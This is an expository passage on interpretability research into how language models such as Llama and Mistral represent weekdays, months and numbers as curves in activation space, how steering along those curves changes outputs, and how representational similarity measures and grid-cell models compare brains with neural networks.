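The square roots place every set of probabilities on a sphere of radius 1, because probabilities add up to 1. Straight-line distance in these coordinates, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = √(½ × sum of (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Compared with ordinary distance, it gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0 to 0.01 changes the square root by 0.1, whereas a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.007.

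This matters because the model puts most of its probability on one day, so the order of the week shows only in the small probabilities it gives the other days. Suppose it gives the correct day a probability of 0.90, each neighbouring day 0.04 and every other day 0.005. In Hellinger distance, the outputs for days two apart are 17 per cent farther apart than those for neighbouring days. In Euclidean distance between the probabilities, the difference is only 4 per cent. Llama's outputs had this kind of pattern, and their averages formed a loop in calendar order, like the activations.

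Wurgaft and colleagues then measured the distances between answers along the activation curve and along the output curve. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When they replaced distance along the activation curve with straight-line distance between activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

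The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both lengths add up steps taken in the same order. Lengths along curves through two unrelated sets of points would also correlate highly if the steps on each curve were roughly equal. Correlations between straight-line distances aren't inflated in this way. Interventions are a better test of whether the two curves are connected.

### Moving along the curve or straight across

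For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to the other through 50 positions, either along the spline or in a straight line. At each position they ran the remaining layers and averaged the output over 16 prompts.

Moving along the spline from Monday to Friday shifted probability to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of words unrelated to the task was higher than that of any single answer.

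A simple calculation suggests why the straight path skips days. If the remaining layers only applied a linear map and converted the resulting scores into probabilities, each day's probability halfway between two activations would be proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. With the invented figures above, Monday and Thursday would each have a probability of 34 per cent at the midpoint between them, while Tuesday and Wednesday would each have only 7 per cent.

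To measure how far a path strayed from the model's normal outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each output *p* with the nearest point *q* on the output curve. The deviation is

−log(sum of √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ))

which is 0 when the two are identical. They added up the deviations over each path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
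| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The deviation was about 2.8 times lower along the curve, on average.

Wurgaft and colleagues also changed only the 64 principal components when steering along the curve, but replaced the whole activation when steering along the straight line. This difference can hardly explain the weekday result, because the 49 weekday prompts differ from one another in at most 48 directions, which all fit within the 64 components. It could contribute to the result for ages, which used 909 prompts.

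These results show that the choice of path affects the output, and they give a practical reason to steer along a curve. They don't show that the arcs between centroids have a meaning. A path through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids will make those days likely, whatever lies between the centroids. Steering in straight segments from each centroid to the next would help test whether the arcs matter. If this worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from visiting the days in order.

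### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting from the outputs they wanted and searching for activations that would produce them:

1. Mark 20 target distributions along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday.
2. Draw a straight path between the Thursday and Sunday centroids in activation space, with 10 adjustable points.
3. Insert activations from this path into the model and measure the Hellinger distance between the outputs and the targets.
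4. Adjust the points to reduce that distance, and repeat.

The search used only the two end points of the activation curve, but its path still bent towards the curve. The researchers measured the match with an *R*² based on each point's distance from the nearest point on the curve. For weekdays, it was 0.77 for the path and 0.42 for a straight line. The corresponding values were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

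This match was not guaranteed, because many different activations could produce the same output. However, the easiest way to make Llama answer "Friday" may be to give it an activation close to those it normally has when the answer is Friday, so the match could again come from the centroids, with little contribution from the arcs. For months, letters and ages, but not weekdays, the search also included a small penalty for changing the length of the activation vector, which may have discouraged shortcuts through the middle.

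### A grid and a car in a valley

The method also works for concepts with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 arbitrary nouns to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words on it, which makes the model's activations take on the shape of the grid. They fitted a curved sheet through the 25 centroids. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions up or down the grid with little horizontal change, and moving along the other did the reverse. Moving in a straight line through activation space again produced jumps. The results were similar for a 9-by-9 grid rolled into a cylinder.

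These words had no such arrangement in the training text. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore argue that training statistics alone can't explain the link between geometry and output, and that the geometry constrains what the model does. But they used their knowledge of the grid to set the sheet's coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that a researcher could find such controls without knowing the arrangement.

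Their small video model of a car in a valley has a truly continuous variable, the car's position. The model turns each frame into 64 numbers, and these activations follow a curve that folds back on itself, so the activations for the car at the left-hand wall are close to those for the car at the goal on the right. Straight-line distance between activations therefore has a correlation of only 0.06 with distance along the output curve, while distance along the activation curve has a correlation of 0.99.

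Most of that agreement is built into the measurement. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position, not from the frames that the model predicted, so both curves came from the same activations. The predicted frames, which were smooth along the curve and garbled on the straight path, are better evidence because the model's own decoder produced them.

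In all the language tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues steered a concept that was also the model's answer and had a known order. They did not steer intermediate steps, such as the starting day when a model calculates another day. They also have not tested the method on less tangible behaviour, such as flattery or refusing a request, where nobody knows the correct shape in advance.

### Searching for something between Monday and Tuesday

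Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of this research, describes both the activations and the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle. Engels and colleagues had also noticed the gaps between the clusters. To try to fill them, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the weekday plane. The early version lay slightly towards Sunday and the late version slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the model can map intermediate times to their expected places on the circle.

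That evidence came from a plot, without an intervention. Gupta and colleagues examined the same idea more closely in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days. At the weekday token, the variation in activity due to the time of day lay almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The first principal component varied mainly with the hour, and the next two mainly with the day.

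The shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen were also present, but they were small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously, with noon at each day's centroid, a time close to midnight should move the activation almost halfway to the next day, or roughly 22 to 30 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted the activation about as much as the time phrases did.

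An intervention then tested whether the model used these small shifts. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a clock time. They moved the weekday activation in three directions by the same distance:

| Direction of movement | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Around the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
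| Random direction off the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, from "late" towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, from "early" towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

If the ring were continuous, moving halfway to the next day would represent a 12-hour shift, but it changed the prediction by about a minute. The model represents the time of day along another direction at the weekday token, and later layers use this information. This is strong evidence against Engels and colleagues' interpretation, at least in Llama, but it doesn't affect their finding that later layers read the day from the circle.

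### Uncertainty between two days

Positions between days could also represent doubt about which day is correct. The smooth transitions reported by Wurgaft and colleagues fit this idea, because probability passes gradually between neighbours. To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop of each sentence.

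As the preference became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near the spoke for one of the two days, the line from the centre through that day's centroid. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the average angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were near that day's spoke. Averaging the two clusters would have wrongly suggested a gradual move around the ring.

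Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave similar results. The clusters separated clearly for days two or three apart, but less clearly for neighbouring days, whose spokes are close together. This is an important gap in the evidence because the continuous account's simplest prediction is that a sentence that expresses uncertainty between neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, should lie on the arc between them.

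Wurgaft and colleagues found a related pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They made the model less certain by asking about additions of up to 20 days. The centroids formed a separate circle for each range of additions, and the circles together formed a curved cylinder. Moving around a circle changed the day, and uncertainty again had its own direction, increasing along the cylinder toward the circles for larger additions.

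### Weekdays in ordinary text

The clock times and statements of doubt might be the wrong candidates for the arcs, so Gupta and colleagues looked at 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the arcs appeared full, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and recorded the activations again. This gave seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the last word, and they subtracted the average activation of the seven from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, leaving seven clusters.

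Most of the original scatter therefore came from context that shifted all seven days together without changing their positions relative to one another. This supports the discrete account, but the result depends on measuring each day relative to the other days in the same context. Without that adjustment, activations from ordinary text do fall between the centroids. A researcher who projects a single activation onto the weekday plane could therefore mistake an effect of context for an intermediate day.

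### Steps and activation plateaus

Gupta and colleagues also tested how later layers respond to positions on the arcs, using a method from research on activation plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions of activation space where small changes have little effect on a model's output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. These regions emerge during training and become more distinct with further training or in larger models. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) points out that plateaus raise questions about continuous features and steering, since a small push inside a plateau may do almost nothing.

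Real activations tend to lie on plateaus, but *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations made by combining directions from a sparse autoencoder lacked these plateaus. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those the model normally produces.

In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday activation in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B around their fitted ring at a constant speed and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly on the arcs between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it developed during the model's computation and did not come only from the final choice of a word.

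Next, they measured sensitivity at points across the disc, inside and outside the ring. At each point they calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in layer 28 changes for a tiny change in each number in layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity in all directions combined. The norm was low in seven regions, each extending outwards from the centre through one of the days like a spoke.

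These spokes match the results of an earlier experiment, in which Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's activation at points all over the disc and concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. They recorded only the highest-scoring answer at each point, so their map could not show whether the output changed gradually or in steps.

The effect also occurred in Mistral 7B, but was much weaker in GPT-2 XL. The figures are the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring:

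| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large figures for movement around the ring confirm that Llama and Mistral respond in steps. They are weaker evidence that the arcs lie outside the model's normal activity, because the output has to change somewhere between Monday and Tuesday. The combined sensitivity is a better guide to that, and in Llama it was only 12 per cent higher between days than at them. In GPT-2 XL the difference was 1 per cent. The sensitivity measurements are therefore only modest evidence that the arcs are abnormal. The time-of-day intervention is stronger evidence that they lack one particular meaning.

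The names of the days could also cause the steps, because a model can output "Monday" or "Tuesday" but no word for a day in between. Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday words from the output and recalculated the probabilities. The effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Scores for unrelated words also rose and fell seven times around the ring. The names therefore amplify the steps but don't fully account for them.

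### Why early and late layers differ

The smooth and stepwise results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues obtained both when they repeated their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday questions. The output changed in steps when they moved the activation at the weekday token in layer 2, and smoothly when they moved it at the final token in layer 28.

They attribute the difference to how many layers remain after the change. Only a few layers follow layer 28, so a change there affects the word scores almost directly. When the map to the scores is nearly linear, the output will blend smoothly between any two neighbouring days, whether or not the point between them represents anything. A change in layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can suppress small departures from the model's usual states and amplify larger ones.

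The two positions also contain different information. The weekday token encodes the day named in the question, while the final token in a late layer encodes the answer. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, steering the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22. Steering the final token had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. This shift happens near the layer where Feucht and colleagues traced Llama's base-10 calendar arithmetic.

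The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found are therefore evidence about a stage when the model has nearly finished computing its answer. They support the claim that later layers use position on the curve, but they can't establish that the model represents weekdays as a continuous quantity throughout its computation.

Gupta and colleagues also qualify their conclusion. Weekdays are discrete, so they are more likely than colours, for example, to form separate states. Researchers don't fully understand what causes plateaus or how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. The spline is only one way to connect the centroids, and another path between two days might pass through less sensitive regions. The results are evidence against treating the fitted weekday curve as continuous, but the question remains open for other curves.

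### Steering a quantity that is continuous

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues avoided the problem of discrete values by studying how Llama 3.2 represents the mean and spread of a series of numbers. They drew whole numbers from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and gave them to the model as text. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could read its whole prediction at once.

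A prompt can have any mean, so intermediate values occur naturally. Sarfati and colleagues recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, all with a standard deviation of 100, and the activations followed a smooth curve. They then tried to move the prediction from a mean of 300 to one of 500 in the last layer:

- Adding half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700 moved the mean towards 500 but made the predicted distribution much wider.
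- Moving along a spline through the centroids changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

For comparison, an equal mixture of distributions with means of 300 and 700 would have the right mean, 500, but a standard deviation of about 224. The straight path thus changed the standard deviation as well as the mean, although the experimenter wanted to change only the mean. Researchers who checked only the mean would have missed this.

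The curve also affects probes. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe for each mean and found that the probes' directions changed gradually from one mean to the next. They could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked progressively worse on pairs of means farther along the curve. The model's representation of the mean is therefore close to linear over short distances but not over the whole range.

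They also steered with these probes. Pushing along a single probe direction widened the distribution. Gradually changing direction to follow the family of probes preserved the distribution's spread while its mean was between about 300 and 500, but not outside that range. Probes can show which directions separate two values without showing where the model's activations lie, so directions that work well for probing may not work well for steering.

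These experiments support a continuous curve better than the weekday experiments do, because real prompts produce the intermediate means and the predictions match them. But the steering took place in the last layer, where Gupta and colleagues' results suggest smooth changes are easiest to obtain. A harder test would be to move the representation of the mean in an early layer and check for steps.

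Without steering, the model leaves the fixed-spread curve when its evidence changes. In another test, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the following ones a mean of 700. The predicted mean moved to 700 quickly, but the distribution widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its normal spread. A wide prediction during the move from 300 to 700 can therefore be natural for this model, though the spline is the better path for an experimenter who wants to change only the mean.

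## What a shared shape says about brains and networks

Heading cells in the fruit fly and month activations in Llama-3.1-8B both form a ring. The fly updates its heading by moving activity around the ring, whereas Llama adds months in base 10, so the same shape can accompany different computations. To infer a shared computation from a shared shape, researchers need a measure of how closely the two systems match and a reason to think that systems with different computations would match less well.

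### Comparing tables of distances

Researchers can't compare a brain and a network unit by unit, because a neuron has no obvious counterpart in the network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the relations between stimuli. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems, measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli in each system, and correlate the two tables of distances.

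Suppose one system places headings on a ring of radius 1, and another places them along a line, with one unit for every 60 degrees:

| Pair of headings | Distance on the ring | Distance on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 1.00 | 1 |
| 60° and 180° | 1.73 | 2 |
| 0° and 180° | 2.00 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.97, although the line puts 359° and 0° at opposite ends and the ring puts them side by side.

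Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, uses similarities instead of distances. The researcher subtracts each system's average pattern, then takes the inner product of every pair of patterns. This gives one table for each system, *K* and *L*, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

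CKA = (sum of *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ) / √(sum of *K*ᵢⱼ² × sum of *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The similarity score is 0.96 for the three headings. With six evenly spaced headings, which include 300°, CKA falls to 0.48 and the RSA correlation to 0.45. Two systems can therefore score high just because the stimuli missed the part where they differ.

CKA is designed to ignore rotations of activation space, the order of the units and the overall scale. It also gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose two networks both encode whether a picture shows an animal, with a variance of 9. One also encodes whether the scene is indoors, and the other whether it is night, each with a variance of 1. If the three features are independent, CKA is 0.99, even though the networks differ in one of their two features.

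Other measures ignore stretching as well as rotation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), for example, finds the weighted sums of units in each system that correlate best. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures give every pair of systems the same score once each system has at least as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli.

### The same function with different distances

None of these measures takes account of the weights that read out the activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show how much this matters in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using linear networks with two layers of weights. For an input **x**, the hidden activity is *W*₁**x** and the output is *W*₂*W*₁**x**. For any invertible matrix *Q*, a network with weights *QW*₁ and *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ gives the same output, but the distances between its hidden patterns are generally different. For example, tripling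 a hidden unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three multiplies that unit's contribution to squared distances by nine.

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without changing its output. They also made the hidden activity of a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier for 1,024 images resemble a picture of two elephants, while keeping its output for every training image the same. Conversely, changing only *W*₂ gives a new function with identical hidden geometry.

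Trained networks don't normally contain elephants, so something must restrict their geometry. Braun and colleagues found that good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. Robustness to noise in the weights does. An error in *W*₂ has a larger effect when hidden activity is large, and an error in *W*₁ has a larger effect when *W*₂ is large, so the most robust network minimises

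‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²

where *X* contains all the inputs. With one hidden unit and an input of 1, weights of 2 and 2 have the same product as weights of 8 and 0.5, but the sum of squares is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second. In larger networks, minimising this sum fixes the whole table of similarities.

A brain with unreliable synapses and a network trained to keep its weights small might therefore develop similar geometry for the same task. But RSA is a reliable guide to function only if both systems have such a constraint, preferably the same one. Networks that minimise the size of their weights can have a different similarity table from those that minimise the sum above, even when they compute the same function.

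### Different geometry, similar dynamics

In recurrent networks, where activity feeds back into the network at each step, researchers can also compare how the activity moves. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying architecture, nonlinearity, size and regularisation strength.

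In one task, each network had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The eight possible memories corresponded to eight stable states at the corners of a rough cube, and unstable states between them directed activity to one corner or another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph for each network to show which states led to which. The graphs were very similar across architectures, but the geometry, measured with a version of CCA, differed systematically with the architecture and the nonlinearity. CKA grouped the networks in the same way.

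In another task, the networks added up one noisy signal and ignored a second. On this task, a trained and an untrained network with the same nonlinearity could resemble each other more than two trained networks with different nonlinearities did. A high similarity score can therefore reflect the type of unit more than what the networks learned.

The agreement in dynamics has limits too. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the rest, less than 10 per cent of the total. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the nonlinearity.

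Dynamics are also the best basis for comparing the compasses of flies and rodents. Chen and colleagues call the two systems "functionally isomorphic" because both hold, update and correct the animal's heading in the same way, although their anatomy is very different.

### Grid cells in trained networks

The best-known test of what a brain and a network share concerns grid cells. Neuroscientists think these cells help an animal track its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. In hand-designed models such as the one in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), researchers choose connections that produce the grid pattern, so the models can't explain why a brain would have it.

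In 2018, Cueva and Wei and, separately, Banino and colleagues trained recurrent networks to path-integrate and reported grid-like units. If grids appear without anyone building them in, path integration may be why brains have them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found problems with both results. Cueva and Wei's grids were square, while those in brains are hexagonal. Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, according to a standard score for six-fold symmetry. Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal grids by adding two conditions:

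1. Units can't have negative firing rates.
2. The network has to report its position as the activity of simulated place cells with a "centre-surround" response. Each is active near one location and suppressed in a ring around it.

The mathematics resembles that of the months in word embeddings. The similarity between the place-cell patterns at two locations depends only on the displacement between them, so the principal components are waves. In one dimension, the strength of a wave with frequency *k* in a centre-surround response is proportional to

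α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²*k*²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²*k*²/2)

where α and σ are the height and width of the centre (E) and the surround (I). Without the surround, the strongest "wave" has a frequency of zero and doesn't repeat. A suitable surround removes the slow waves, and an intermediate frequency becomes the strongest.

In two dimensions, waves of that frequency are about equally strong in every direction, and three of them at 60 degrees to one another form a hexagonal grid. Their sum has peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5. Two perpendicular waves form a square grid, and their sum has peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. This gives an intuition for why requiring firing rates to be non-negative favours hexagons.

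### What the grids depend on

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete reported on more than 11,000 networks trained to path-integrate. Most tracked position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that passed a threshold for being grid-like. No network developed grids when the training target was a pair of coordinates or place cells without a surround. Grids also disappeared when the researchers gave the simulated place cells several firing locations and a range of field sizes, as real ones have, although the networks tracked position as accurately as before.

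The grid spacing depended on the width of the target, as the formula implies, because doubling both widths halves the frequency of the strongest wave. Almost every network with grids had only one spacing, whereas a rat has several modules, and the spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids appear robustly wherever their theory predicts them and are absent elsewhere. This accounts for many of the failures, including those of networks trained to output coordinates. It fits less well with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that most networks failed to form grids even with settings in the range where the theory allows them. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path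 Integrators* that researchers insert the grids through choices unrelated to path integration.

Sorscher and colleagues' own results support part of the criticism. They also obtained hexagonal grids in a feedforward network that does no path integration, as long as it met the same two conditions. Hexagonal units in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that path integration explains grid cells. It is still unclear whether brains meet the second condition, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells lack the suppressed ring.

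*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these models, links path integration to the alignment of the grids. A model that only has to encode position efficiently can produce cells with hexagonal firing patterns, but their grids point in different directions. When the model also has to path-integrate, the grids line up, as they do within a biological module. The torus recorded in rats depends on this alignment, so it is better evidence for path integration than the hexagonal patterns of single cells are.

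According to the review, no trained network has been shown to use the mechanism built into the hand-designed models. That mechanism relies on conjunctive cells, which combine a grid pattern with a preferred direction and update position the way rotation cells update heading. So even if the trained networks and the brain share a torus, they may not move activity around it in the same way.

A published comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* identifies a problem with using a model to establish both what grid cells are for and what the biological constraints are. Researchers can produce grids in the model by adjusting either one. A model can test what grid cells are for if the constraints are already known, or help identify the constraints if the purpose is already known.

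### Predicting recordings from networks

Sorscher and colleagues also report that trained networks fit recordings of neurons better than hand-designed models do. Such comparisons often use linear regression to predict each neuron's activity from the network's units. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison in which networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues' own results, however, suggest that these networks contain few grid cells.

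They suspect that some networks predict well because their activity has more dimensions, which gives the regression more patterns to combine. Among the architectures they tested, those with a higher participation ratio made better predictions. They call this preliminary, but Braun and colleagues found a similar effect in linear networks, where hidden activity that included irrelevant information predicted other networks' activity well, even when the networks computed different functions.

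### Place cells and grid cells in language models

Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count features to place cells. Part of the resemblance comes from the method, because the features are directions in a sparse dictionary, which tends to divide any curve into short ranges.

The comparison is better founded for the curve, because both systems have to distinguish many neighbouring values with limited resources. In *On the optimality of grid cells*, Papadimitriou (2016) proved that a population encoding position along a line is most sensitive to small movements when its tuning curves are close to sine waves. The ripples in Haiku's curve likewise move neighbouring counts farther apart. The systems share this reason for a shape, but their mechanisms differ. Haiku recomputes the count at each token, while an attractor network holds a position and updates it.

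Llama's number circles are related to grid modules in a similar way. One module's activity repeats across the room, so it leaves the position ambiguous, but modules with different spacings can together resolve the ambiguity. For example, codes with periods of 3 and 4 can distinguish 12 positions. Llama also combines fast and slow cycles, but its periods of 2, 5 and 10 match decimal notation and also appear in how often different numbers occur in text. Neither of these can explain the spacing of grid cells.

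The closest mathematical match is between the months in word embeddings and the grids in Sorscher and colleagues' networks, because in both cases the similarity between two months or two positions depends only on their separation. But this cause is too general to imply a shared computation, since it also operates in a feedforward network that doesn't track movement, and word embeddings don't perform any computation.

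Other comparisons rely only on how similar the patterns look. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and conclude that grid coding is effective for both brains and artificial networks. Smoothed noise can look as grid-like as some trained units, so such a claim needs at least a comparison with noise, and then evidence that the network performs worse without the pattern.

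Interventions could test for a shared mechanism more directly. When researchers moved the bump in a fly's brain, it stayed in its new position and the fly turned to correct its heading. Moving an activation along a curve in Llama or Haiku also changes the output, just as moving the bump changed the fly's behavior. The bump's persistence has no direct equivalent in these models, because a token's activation passes through the layers only once and doesn't have to persist over time.
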